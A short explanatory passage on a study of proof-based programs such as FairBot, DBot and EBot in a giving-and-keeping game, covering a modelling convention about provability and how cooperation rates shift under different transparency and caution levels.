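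The thresholds also depend on a convention for FairBot's encounters with DBot and EBot, two of the eight programs. The researchers assumed that FairBot finds no proof that either program will give, so it keeps while the other program gives. FairBot can prove that these programs will give only by proving that a search for a proof will fail. DBot, for example, gives to FairBot because FairBot keeps from an unconditional defector, and FairBot does that because it finds no proof that the defector will give. To prove that DBot will give, FairBot therefore has to prove that its own search would fail against the defector. Logicians do not know whether such a proof can be short enough for FairBot to find.

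They then repeated the analysis, assuming instead that both programs cooperate in these encounters. With full transparency, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. With partial transparency, populations still cooperated fully when transparency was high, but there was no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, full cooperation was also possible in some ranges of low transparency, but became impossible as transparency rose, then possible again as it rose further.
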